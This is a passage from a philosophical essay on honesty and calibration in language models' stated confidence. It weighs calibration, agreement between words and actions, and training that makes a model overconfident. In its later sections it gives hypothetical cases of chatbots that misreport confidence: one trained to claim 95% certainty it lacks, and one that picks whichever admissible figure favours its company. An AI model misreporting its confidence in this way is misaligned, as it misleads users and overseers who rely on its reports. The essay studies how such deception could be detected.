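Calibration doesn't give a single value either, because the claim about this bridge belongs to many groups of claims. The model might be right 70% of the time about bridges, 85% about nineteenth-century buildings and 60% about small towns. Each figure is calibrated for its own group, so someone has to choose the group, just as someone had to choose the measure.

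Calibration also seems to be a form of reliability, not honesty. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is inaccurate but not dishonest. Suppose two advisers both say "95%" about claims that are true 70% of the time. One thinks she is right 95% of the time. The other knows the figure is 70% and exaggerates to keep her clients. They have the same calibration error, but only the second is dishonest. We would respond to them differently, because the first needs better evidence or practice at estimating, while the second could correct her figures today.

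We could instead require a model's words to match its actions. This keeps more of the ordinary idea of honesty, since we call someone insincere when she praises a restaurant but never eats there. If the model says it is 95% sure of the date but always looks it up before using it in a timeline, its statement is a poor guide to what it relies on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gives a practical reason for this requirement. A medical system might fail to ask a patient an important question because it is too sure of its diagnosis, or because it treats questions as a burden on the patient. Its developer can tell which only if the system's stated confidence explains its choices.

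Statements and actions can easily agree in unhelpful ways, though. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes an agent that states a random probability and then picks an action at random. It passes the test of whether its actions reveal anything its statements leave out, because neither carries any information. This is one reason the researchers also require actions to shift with the stated probability.

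A model's actions may also imply different credences. It might accept bets on the bridge that make sense only if its credence is above 0.90, yet check the date whenever a mistake would matter, as if its credence were 0.60. The norm of matching words to actions would then have the original problem again, since there would be no single credence to match. When the actions are consistent, the norm rules out saying one thing while relying on another, which is a real kind of insincerity. It still allows a speaker to pretend consistently, by acting with the same false confidence that she states.

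### Changing the confidence to fit the words

A developer can also make a model satisfy the norm by changing its credence instead of its words. Suppose a company's chatbot says "definitely" about everything, and users complain that it contradicts itself. The company trains it to give the same answer every time. The model now says it is 99% sure about the bridge, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99, and reaches "Yes" in 99 of 100 runs. All three measures agree with its words, even though nobody has learned anything new about the bridge.

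This could happen without anyone intending it, because post-training often makes models overconfident. A developer who tested only whether a model's words matched its measured confidence might see this as progress in honesty.

The same objection applies to honesty based on belief. A saleswoman who doubts that a heater is safe might take a pill that makes her certain it is. She is then sincere when she tells customers it is safe, but she did wrong by taking the pill. If a company trains a model to be sure, the company made that decision and is at fault, even if the model's words now match its confidence. Hofweber and colleagues make the related point that when developers train a model to hold a new belief, the change is an outside modification, not the model's rational response to reasons.

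They add that the model must still be coherent afterwards, however it acquired the new belief. A model that is 99% sure of a claim about the bridge's age should be about 1% sure that the claim is false, accept bets on it at long odds, and be surprised by a local history that dates the bridge to 1903. Training on one kind of answer may not change all of these. If the model says "99%" but gives up the claim on weak evidence, the training has probably changed its answers more than its confidence.

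A thorough enough developer could change everything at once, and then only the world would show the difference. Suppose that answers like this one are right 60% of the time. With a confidence of 0.60, the model's average squared error is 0.24. With a confidence of 0.99, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.4 × 0.99² ≈ 0.39

A developer who must satisfy both the matching norm and a calibration standard can't succeed by making the model more confident unless it also becomes right more often. Outsiders could check this without deciding which measure of confidence counts as the model's credence. For example, if training raises the rate at which a model repeats its answers from 60% to 99% while its accuracy stays at 60%, the model has become more confident but no better informed.

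### Misreporting that nobody can detect

A model might also misreport its confidence on purpose, as the heater chatbot did, and researchers who measure its credence from its answers may never notice. For example, a tour company might train a chatbot to say that the bridge is Victorian, even though the chatbot's internal states represent the date as doubtful. If all three measures give 0.95, the chatbot will appear honest when it says it is 95% confident.

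Hofweber and colleagues define credence in a way that leaves out models that can lie. They say that making sense of lying would require an account of what a model believes that doesn't depend on the text it produces, and that it is unclear whether anyone can provide one. Even when their measure finds a mismatch between a model's confidence words and its credence, they treat it as a failure of coherence. A person who says "I'm certain" when she is only fairly sure may be lying, but she may just be careless with words. A mismatch would be better evidence of dishonesty if it always favoured the same party, or appeared only when the model was talking to customers.

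One reply is that undetected dishonesty is still dishonesty. This reply is open to anyone who thinks a model's credence is a state behind its answers, but not to someone who defines credence by those answers, because on that view the tour company's chatbot has nothing to misreport. The reply also doesn't need the credence to be a single number. If the chatbot's internal states left its credence anywhere between 0.30 and 0.60, "95%" would still overstate every value in that range.

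Another reply is practical. A chatbot can do worse by acting as if its lie were true. Suppose a bet wins it 2 points if the bridge opened before 1900 and loses it 19 if it didn't. At a credence of 0.95 the bet is worth 0.95 points on average, so the chatbot has to accept it to keep up the pretence. If its real credence is 0.60, it can expect to lose 6.4 points. The tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* rely on the same tradeoff, because a model that uses its real estimate to make better decisions also reveals that estimate. To hide it completely, the model has to decide as badly as if it didn't have the information.

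But this works only if the model has something to lose. The tour company's chatbot loses nothing if it recommends the bridge and the customer's trip is wasted. To catch a dishonest recommendation, researchers would have to examine the model's internal states with probes, and it is hard to treat those readings as the model's own confidence.

People can also lie undetected, about beliefs as well as credences, but a credence with no single value makes dishonesty easier to hide. Suppose the model whose admissible figures are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 works for the tour company. When a customer is deciding whether to buy a ticket, it says it is 95% sure the bridge is Victorian. When a customer asks the company to guarantee the date, it says 60%. Each figure is admissible, so neither answer is clearly dishonest, but the model is choosing between them according to what benefits the company. Testing single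 sentences won't catch this, so researchers would have to compare the model's answers across conversations or require it to use the same measure in all of them. That is a good reason to fix a measure by convention, even if the choice is arbitrary.
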